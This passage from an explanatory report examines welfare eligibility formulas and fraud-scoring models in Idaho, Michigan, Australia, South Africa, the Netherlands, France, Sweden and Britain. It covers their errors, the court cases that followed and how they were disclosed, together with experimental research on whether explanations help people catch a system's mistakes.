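It is less certain how many budgets were too low. Department officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants an inadequate budget, which would be roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people, but the department had never checked. While the department still offered human reviews, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This is a strong sign that something was wrong, although it isn't an error rate for the whole program, since people with low budgets had the most reason to ask for a review. The department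 responded to budget disputes by abolishing these reviews and letting its managers raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Hearing officers could send a case back but couldn't change a budget.

The notices described in the ruling came with a copy of the claimant's completed calculation. The courts still found them inadequate because they didn't explain why a budget had gone down. If the formula changed while a claimant's needs stayed the same, she would have needed both the old and new calculations to see why her budget fell.

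Claimants also couldn't check the answers that went into the formula. Assessors filled in a booklet of about 20 pages, added up the scores and copied them by hand onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let claimants look at parts of the booklet, but they couldn't copy it or use it at a hearing because its publisher held the copyright, so a claimant who spotted an adding mistake could not have proved it. In June 2016, the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the formulas, software and underlying data.

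The dispute recurred when the state, which had agreed to build a new tool, chose another assessment whose publisher kept the manual secret from claimants while selling it online for $130. A federal magistrate judge wrote that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, and the publisher pulled out. In March 2025, the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt because it still had no new tool almost three years after the deadline (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). The department told legislators that it had gone "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Meanwhile, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects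 them from the faulty cuts but doesn't ensure that their budgets meet their present needs.

### Michigan and Robodebt: income in the wrong weeks

Michigan's MiDAS system checked unemployment claims for hidden earnings. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could issue fraud findings and penalties without any human decision. One of its methods was to spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no wages for the second half. Averaging would assign him $500 for every week, so each of his claims for the second half would look false.

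The notices gave people little chance to object. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June and did not cancel the finding until September 2015. Teddy Broe never saw his notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The Michigan Supreme Court described both cases in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), which allowed wrongly accused people to seek damages.

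Bauserman and Broe each won a reversal of their own case, but the wider pattern took longer to emerge. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants who later became the agency's director, with exposing it. The state and the US Department of Labor then reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

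The often-repeated 93% comes from that first batch. The state's complete review covered 62,784 cases that had not been appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken part. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. The 85% is therefore the rate of false fraud findings, and a smaller share of people had been entitled to all the money they received.

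Staff let through many wrong findings in the cases they handled. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports 6,872 reversals among the cases with staff involvement, 72% of which came from averaging quarterly wages. Averaging was the agency's practice, so an employee who followed it would have agreed with the computer. The federal labor department later disallowed the practice.

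In another 7.5% of those reversals, the missing information had reached the agency after the decision, but nobody had gone back to the case. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, across the system as a whole, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a fault in importing data, so that MiDAS often accused people without the information it needed. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people.

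Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made the averaging mistake on a national scale. The welfare agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency demanded benefits back unless the person could disprove the debt. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income. She might have to find pay slips several years old to disprove the debt.

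The averaging method was already known. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't appeal or change its practice, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants couldn't use his reasoning.

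The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former recipient of student benefits. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. As in Michigan, some of them may have owed something, but the agency had no lawful evidence of how much.

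### South Africa: when a deposit counts as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month, about US$23. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the agency verified their income by checking bank accounts and government databases. In many cases the rules treated the computer's decision as final, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley's article *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). Appeals were also made online.

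One test was whether money had arrived in the applicant's account. The system could count a deposit as income even if it was a loan or cash the applicant was holding for someone else. Applicants would have known the difference but had little opportunity to explain it, and people without internet access had trouble applying at all.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. They challenged the regulations, so their case didn't depend on finding a software error. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026. Regardless of the outcome, the bank checks can't determine from a deposit alone why someone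 received the money.

Nobody has established how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022 and attributes the fall to the stricter online process. Some of those who dropped out may have had income, so the difference can't be used as a count of wrongful denials.

### Australia's disability assessment: a dispute before the launch

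The Australian government plans to use I-CAN, a structured assessment of support needs, to help determine funding under the National Disability Insurance Scheme. It calls the tool the gold standard. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported in September that an independent researcher had told the Senate nobody had properly validated or independently reviewed the tool, which could affect 800,000 people. The tool may also legally be medical software, but according to Weisenberger nobody had asked the regulator to approve it.

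The criticism doesn't show that I-CAN would set anyone's funding too low, since an unproven tool can still work well. But in Idaho, department staff brainstormed one of the two assessments used in the budget formula and never validated it, and years later they still couldn't tell a judge how many budgets were too small. Australia could avoid this problem by having clinicians assess a sample of participants without seeing the tool's results, then comparing their assessments with the tool's before funding depends on it.

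### Would a readable calculation have caught these errors?

If the agencies had sent each claimant her completed calculation, with every value they used, she could have recognized the error in some of these systems but not all.

| System | Main error | Could the claimant have seen it in her own calculation? | From launch or change until the agency or a court acted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | The software left out diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy | Only if she also had the correct method | 2 years 4 months |
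| Idaho | Poor data made the dollar amounts unreliable | No | 4 years 8 months |
| Michigan | Wages appeared in weeks without work | Yes | 1 year 10 months |
| Robodebt | Income appeared in fortnights without work | Yes | More than 4 years |
| South Africa | Loans and other deposits counted as income | Yes | 2 years 9 months |

(In Arkansas and Idaho, court orders protected some claimants earlier.)

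The bottom three errors concern facts the claimant knows from her own life, such as which weeks she worked and who lent her money. The Idaho error lay in other people's records, and no explanation of a single budget could have revealed it. The Arkansas case falls in between. With the individual notices that the federal court required, a claimant could catch a nurse's mistake, such as a record that an amputee had no foot problems. A claimant would be much less likely to catch a missing condition, because she would have to notice that diabetes wasn't on the list.

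Seeing an error was not enough for claimants to get it corrected. Robodebt is the clearest example, since the government continued the scheme after its own lawyers and a tribunal member had pointed out the flaw. In Idaho, a hearing officer who was sure that a budget was too low had no power to raise it. In Oregon, according to Brown and colleagues, claimants alleged that a hidden formula set their hours of care and that the assessor could not change them.

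The algorithms' simplicity helped once a court had forced disclosure. De Liban could work through Arkansas's algorithm himself, and three experts could analyze Idaho's for about $40,000. With a large neural network, the lawyers would have had no list of dollar amounts to question, although they could still have tested the model on invented cases and examined its training data. This advantage of interpretable models benefited claimants only after they had found a lawyer. Eppink told the Senate that his clients were lucky to reach him when he was free to take their case, and that his team worked more than 2,000 hours to reach a settlement.

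### What the known cases leave out

A court record exists only if someone suspected an error and had the means to pursue it, so these cases leave out systems that work well and systems whose errors nobody has noticed. They can't show how often eligibility systems fail, or whether readable systems fail less often than black boxes. They also don't allow a direct comparison between the two types, because all five systems were simple enough to follow. The learned black-box models with a public record of harm are mostly European fraud-scoring models.

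Some errors are found through individual cases. Michigan refused Medicaid to a disabled woman in 2025, and her lawyer traced the refusal to an IT error and got the decision overturned, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Only the agency and its contractor can say how many other people the same error affected.

Michigan's review of MiDAS is unusual because the state also rechecked findings that nobody had appealed, which lets us estimate what share of wrong findings appeals alone would have caught. Reviewers reversed about 44,100 of these findings, while appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. Even if all the appealed findings were wrong, only about 10% of wrong findings had gone through an appeal. That share is smaller than in any scenario of the previous section's invented example, although it reflects people who never saw their notices as well as people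 who chose not to appeal.

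## What happened when agencies scored claims for investigation?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained a model on past welfare investigations and used it to choose whom to investigate. Rotterdam's model was a black box that combined 500 decision trees and took 315 inputs, while Amsterdam's was interpretable and took 15. In both cities, a high score could lead to demands for bank statements, a home visit and eventually a benefit cut or a demand for repayment, but it didn't stop anyone's benefits by itself. Both cities let journalists examine their models, and both abandoned them over bias.

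### Rotterdam: 500 trees and 315 inputs

Rotterdam built its model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 claimants. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the file for a set of charts it sent the journalists.

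The inputs included age, gender, neighborhood, caseworkers' comments on claimants' physical appearance, and roughly 20 facts about language. Each decision tree applied up to nine tests to these inputs. The city referred the highest-ranked people for investigation, an average of about 1,000 a year.

Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. When the city investigated a random sample of claimants, about 21% had broken some rule, deliberately or not. If the model raised that share by half, to about 32%, then roughly 680 of every 1,000 people it picked had broken no rule.

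To test for bias, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one listing every claimant as a woman and the other listing every claimant as a man, and ran both through the model. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any difference in scores came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. When the journalists changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be placed there as people with good Dutch. Parents were overrepresented among high scorers in the original data by a factor of about 1.7, but recording everyone as having a child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other facts associated with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

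The journalists could do all this without understanding the 500 trees, just as Escher and Banovic could test the Pennsylvania website without its code.

The journalists showed that women got higher scores than otherwise identical men. They could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. The higher scores alone do not prove that it was, since some groups may break the rules more often. The training data are a firmer reason to distrust the model. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher, yet only 52 people in the data were under 27. A representative dataset of that size would have had about 880.

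Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, asked whether better explanations would have made Rotterdam's system safe. They identified five hazards:

- poor or inappropriate data
- staff misreading the model's output
- claimants never learning that a model had picked them
- the difficulty of complaining about a model's choice
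- repeated investigations of people whom the city had already cleared

They concluded that even perfect explanations could have reduced only two of the five, apparently the misreading and the difficulty of complaining. Explaining a score can't help a claimant who doesn't know she has been scored. The explanations would also have been far from perfect. When Buszydlik and colleagues generated counterfactual explanations for the model, some required changes to as many as 70 inputs.

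A simpler type of model would not have solved this on its own. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that even a logistic regression is unreadable with 315 inputs. An auditor checking every pair of inputs for a combined effect would have to examine 49,455 pairs.

An independent commission of officials and academics reached a similar view of the boosted trees. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) accepted that cities may use risk profiles under strict conditions, but found this kind of model too complex for a city to justify a selection to the person selected. The city could tell her only how many of the trees had selected her because of her age and how many because of her housing. With a simple profile, it could name the age range and the type of housing. The commission advised cities to use simpler models, tell people the criteria and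 keep choosing some cases at random.

### Amsterdam: 15 inputs and a live test

By then Amsterdam had already tried a simpler model. Its Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model whose curves a person can inspect one at a time. It was meant to take over the first screening of new welfare applications from caseworkers and decide which ones to send to an investigator. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

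The model's 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and obvious substitutes for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Any application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 claimants, advocates and others, asked the city to stop it, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling everyone to find them was disproportionate. In response, the city dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project.

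It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then checked the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The results depended on how one defined fairness, as figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the original model show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
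| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the second, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalize the third measure so that every group would bear the same burden of unnecessary investigations.

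It could have equalized the second measure as well, but only by creating another inequality. The third row is the product of the first two (for non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%), so making both rows equal means flagging the same share of each group. The other figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had the label "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch. A model that flagged both groups equally often and was right equally often would therefore miss more of the labeled cases among non-Dutch applicants. Somebody has to decide which inequality is the least bad, because the model's curves can't settle that question.

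To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whom caseworkers had found worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western nationalities. It did the reverse among people with nothing to investigate. When the city tested the new model on the same applications, the model wrongly flagged both groups about equally often. But the correction covered only nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

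Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, objected that correcting for one characteristic could still leave migrant women, for example, worse off, and that such combinations would be hard to detect. The city went ahead with a live pilot, which began between April and June 2023 (sources differ on the date). The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked each flagged application, a second investigated it if necessary, and someone in another department made the decision.

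The bias came back in the opposite direction. This table shows which group was more likely to get a wrong flag at each stage:

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, same applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot was small enough that the difference between women and men could be partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

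Accounts of the pilot also conflict on whether the model worked. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. The journalists' account is better supported, because they published their figures and the city's summary gives none. But the city ran the journalists' tests itself, for privacy reasons, and couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

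A plausible explanation for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of claimants. A model trained on such data greatly overestimates the chance that a claimant deserves investigation. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved an investigation, and the two groups were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of only about 9%, and an even chance would correspond to a score of about 0.93. The city could have corrected the excess flags by raising the threshold, but it had no such simple remedy for the reversal of the bias.

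In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. Some staff wanted another year to improve it, but Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

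Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, calling this "a bit like no decision". His criticism has some merit, because the city held the model to a standard of proof that its caseworkers had never met, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. But the pilot had given the city little reason to think the model was better.

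### What interpretability gave Amsterdam

Because the list of inputs was short, outsiders could object before the model scored any real applications. The Participation Council objected to the use of age, and the city removed it. A few meetings would not have been enough to discuss 315 inputs in this way. Journalists could also create an imaginary applicant and trace how the model scored her.

To test for bias, however, the city had to compare the outcomes of real investigations group by group. The model had no curve for nationality, so nobody could read its effect directly. Nationality could still influence the scores indirectly, since inputs such as the number of addresses may differ between groups. In Rotterdam, the journalists could change gender and see how the score changed because gender was an input. Leaving sensitive facts out of a model is often sensible, but it rules out that direct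 test.

The Dutch student finance agency chose which student-grant recipients to investigate with a risk profile based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) audited the profile in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, using data on more than 250,000 students. Although anyone could have followed the model, Buszydlik and colleagues list it among those that unfairly targeted students from non-European backgrounds.

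Interpretability couldn't improve Amsterdam's labels either. The city admitted that its staff had relied partly on subjective judgment when they marked old cases as worth investigating. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, an accurate curve would show the pattern their suspicion left in the data. A reader might notice that the curve looked odd, but couldn't tell from it what the applicants had done.

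A readable model also didn't lead people to agree that the city should use one. The council in Amsterdam called the use of age discriminatory. A year later, El Aazani and colleagues considered Rotterdam's inputs and listed age as an acceptable criterion. Both knew what the input was, but they disagreed about whether a government may treat people differently because of it. De Zwart questioned the purpose of the system and asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

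The purpose of a selection also affects which errors matter. El Aazani and colleagues would let a city use more inputs if the people selected got help with their paperwork instead of a strict check. Someone who struggles with written Dutch is more likely to make a mistake on a form, which is a good reason to offer her help but not to treat her as a suspect.

### What outsiders could inspect elsewhere

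The Dutch childcare benefits scandal made all of these models politically dangerous. Over six years, the tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, many of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports says it remains unclear how large a part a machine learning model played, since the authority also selected parents by other methods. Accounts of the scandal often blame an algorithm anyway. The Dutch data protection regulator and journalists criticized the model for using income and whether a claimant was a Dutch national. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs could make these objections. The authority abandoned the model only after the scandal came to light.

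France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions. The model was a logistic regression, which is interpretable, so the group could see from the weights that a low income or unemployment raised a person's score. It was a black box to claimants only because the agency kept it secret. Campaigners have since taken the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. The court can't settle that claim from the weights alone, because people with unstable incomes may also have more errors in their files. It would need to know how often the investigations of each group found nothing.

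Sweden's social insurance agency refused to release its model for choosing which claims for parental benefit to investigate. In 2024, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and its partners instead analyzed data on outcomes that a government inspectorate had collected. They found that the model disproportionately picked women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The journalists could see whom the model picked but not which inputs were responsible, which was the opposite of the evidence La Quadrature du Net had in France.

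Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published some analysis of its models but not the models themselves. The best-known one screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance lets new claimants borrow against their first payment, which also makes it a target for false claims. The department introduced the model in 2021 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances, and in 2025 it was the department's only machine learning model in large-scale use.

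The department published a fairness assessment of the model in July 2025. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department's analyses of this model and several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. As in France, a disparity in who gets picked doesn't show whether the model is wrong more often about some groups, but it is a reason to check. Outsiders can't do that without the outcomes of the investigations.

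Other outsiders have also had to rely on documents. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, based its review of the advances model on the fairness assessment, a published transparency record and reports by other public bodies. The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years pressing for details and explains in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers at the department review every referred case but don't see the risk score. They therefore can't be swayed by how high the score is, but they also can't question it.

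The department has also changed what it uses models for, and its statements to Parliament have been hard to follow. In December 2024 a minister said the department didn't use algorithmic risk scores to select claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, which check existing Universal Credit claims (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and the rates for different groups. The department replied that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to pick claims for review, with staff making all the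 decisions.

These statements may be consistent, since the test came almost two years after the minister's answer and a review is not formally a fraud investigation. But a claimant who has to send in months of bank statements may see no difference between a review and an investigation, and the MP could not have learned from the October reply that a test was under way or about to begin.

The test matters because it could affect many people. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that by March 2025 the department had reviewed 1.15 million claims and estimated that this had saved £581 million, or about £505 per review. The share of incorrect claims was lower than the department had expected. A model that chose claims better could spare many people a pointless review. To show that the model did so, the department would have to publish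 the share of incorrect claims among those the model picked and among those the department would have picked without it, separately for each group.

### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

Agencies often reply that they can't reveal more because fraudsters would use the information. DWP officials told MPs this could happen if the department published too much, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The Dutch government gave a similar reason for secrecy about SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, and withheld the risk model even from the court hearing a legal challenge to the system. The court ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts.

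The argument has some force, but how much depends on the inputs, because a claimant can lower her score only by changing one of them. In Rotterdam the most important input was age, which nobody can change. Missed appointments also raised the score, but a claimant who turned up to keep her score down would be doing what the city wanted. Buszydlik and colleagues count such inputs as an advantage of explanations, because they give claimants some control over their scores. Other inputs concerned housemates who share costs. A dishonest claimant has a reason to hide a housemate even if she doesn't know about the model, because her benefit depends on who lives with her.

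The risk is probably greater with advances on Universal Credit. Someone who files false claims under invented or stolen identities can choose most of the details and try different versions until one gets through. Publishing the exact weights and the threshold would make that easier. Small clues could also help: if a model flagged everyone with savings just below the legal limit, people who lied about their savings would learn to report a lower figure.

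None of these agencies has published evidence that disclosure led to gaming, but the disclosures so far are a poor test of whether it does. Rotterdam released its model after the city had stopped using it. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in a public register around the time of the pilot, but the entry describes the types of data and not the weights. Smart Check performed worse in the pilot than in earlier tests. Gaming could in principle be one reason, but the badly chosen threshold is a simpler explanation for the extra flags.

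The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters applies to only part of what outsiders have asked for. A fraudster gains nothing from learning what share of investigations ended without a finding, or how that share differs between women and men. Telling a claimant after an investigation that a model had selected her would reveal very little. An agency can also release a version of its model that it no longer uses, as happened in France, or let an independent auditor run the current one in confidence. These measures would have been enough to expose most of the problems in this section, including the shortage of young people in Rotterdam's data and the bias-checking script that the city wrote but never used.

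An agency that worries about claimants gaming its model can measure the problem by continuing to investigate some people at random. Suppose Rotterdam checked 200 of its 30,000 claimants this way each year. Even a claimant with a low risk score would have a 1 in 150 chance of being checked, which is a weak deterrent. But if claimants were learning to game the model, the random checks would find more rule-breaking over time among those with low scores.

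## Do explanations help people notice when a system is wrong?

Amsterdam had one employee check each application that its model flagged before a second employee investigated it. That safeguard works only if the first employee notices when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people do this in many experiments, mostly with participants recruited and paid online. In most of these, people who saw explanations made no better decisions than people who saw only the prediction, and explanations often led people to follow the system more, whether or not it was right. In a few experiments, explanations did help people catch errors, probably because they gave people something they could check quickly.

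### How researchers measure reliance

In the standard experiment, one group decides alone, a second sees the system's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups is necessary to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this design for a two-choice task and found that predictions tended to help, while explanations added no specific benefit.

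Researchers then split the results by whether the system was right. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. For a yes-or-no decision, the two combine like this:

share of correct decisions = p × r + (1 − p) × w

An explanation can make decisions more accurate without making people any better at spotting errors. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 7.5 points because people follow more right outputs and falls by 2.5 points because they override fewer wrong ones, for a net gain of 5 points. If the system were right only half the time, the same change in behavior would have no effect on accuracy.

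Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that a person who agrees with a system's wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. In many experiments, participants therefore make a decision before seeing the system's advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues describe an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations showing which features mattered raised the first rate but had no significant effect on the second.

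*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance from people's decisions, not just from their stated trust. The studies tried several ways to improve reliance, including explanations. Seven found a positive effect, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the early experiments on risk scores in 2019. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai and colleagues, 2021) describes the task. Participants estimated how likely a defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Green and Chen found that people couldn't reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own, and didn't rely on the score more when it performed better. The task may have been unusually demanding.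 Lai and colleagues note that such a fine scale could make a model's output harder to assess and use than a yes-or-no prediction.

Other studies from those years reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI support, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Almost anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy.

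Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI support saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted phrases from the review or a short written argument for the answer.

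On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either, even when an expert wrote them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

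The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to distrust the AI. If so, the explanations helped with mistakes that were mostly easy to notice already.

In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues compared explanations that listed important features with explanations that showed similar examples. Neither kind, nor a combination of the two, improved how participants relied on the model's advice. The examples seemed to make the model easier to understand, but participants who saw them relied more on its wrong advice. Staff could therefore tell an agency that they understand the explanations even when the explanations are making their decisions worse.

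Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are consistent with this pattern. Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that AI support improved people's performance but that adding explanations had no further effect. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Neither average rules out a useful explanation for a particular task, but an agency shouldn't assume that its own explanations help.

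### Seeing inside the model

Most of these experiments added an explanation to a black-box model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead tested whether seeing an interpretable model's workings helps people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some could read the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the predictions were the same across versions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

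People who could read the two-feature formula were best at working out what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but worse than they would have done if they had always accepted its predictions.

The researchers also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the formula, including that figure, corrected the price less than those who saw a black box. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

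Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so busy with the formula that they overlooked the odd apartment. In their last experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the readable formula almost disappeared. In another, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a readable formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. People who could see the full eight-feature formula generally did worst. This fits the results of *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), in which 1,000 participants made more mistakes in following a model by hand as the number of steps grew.

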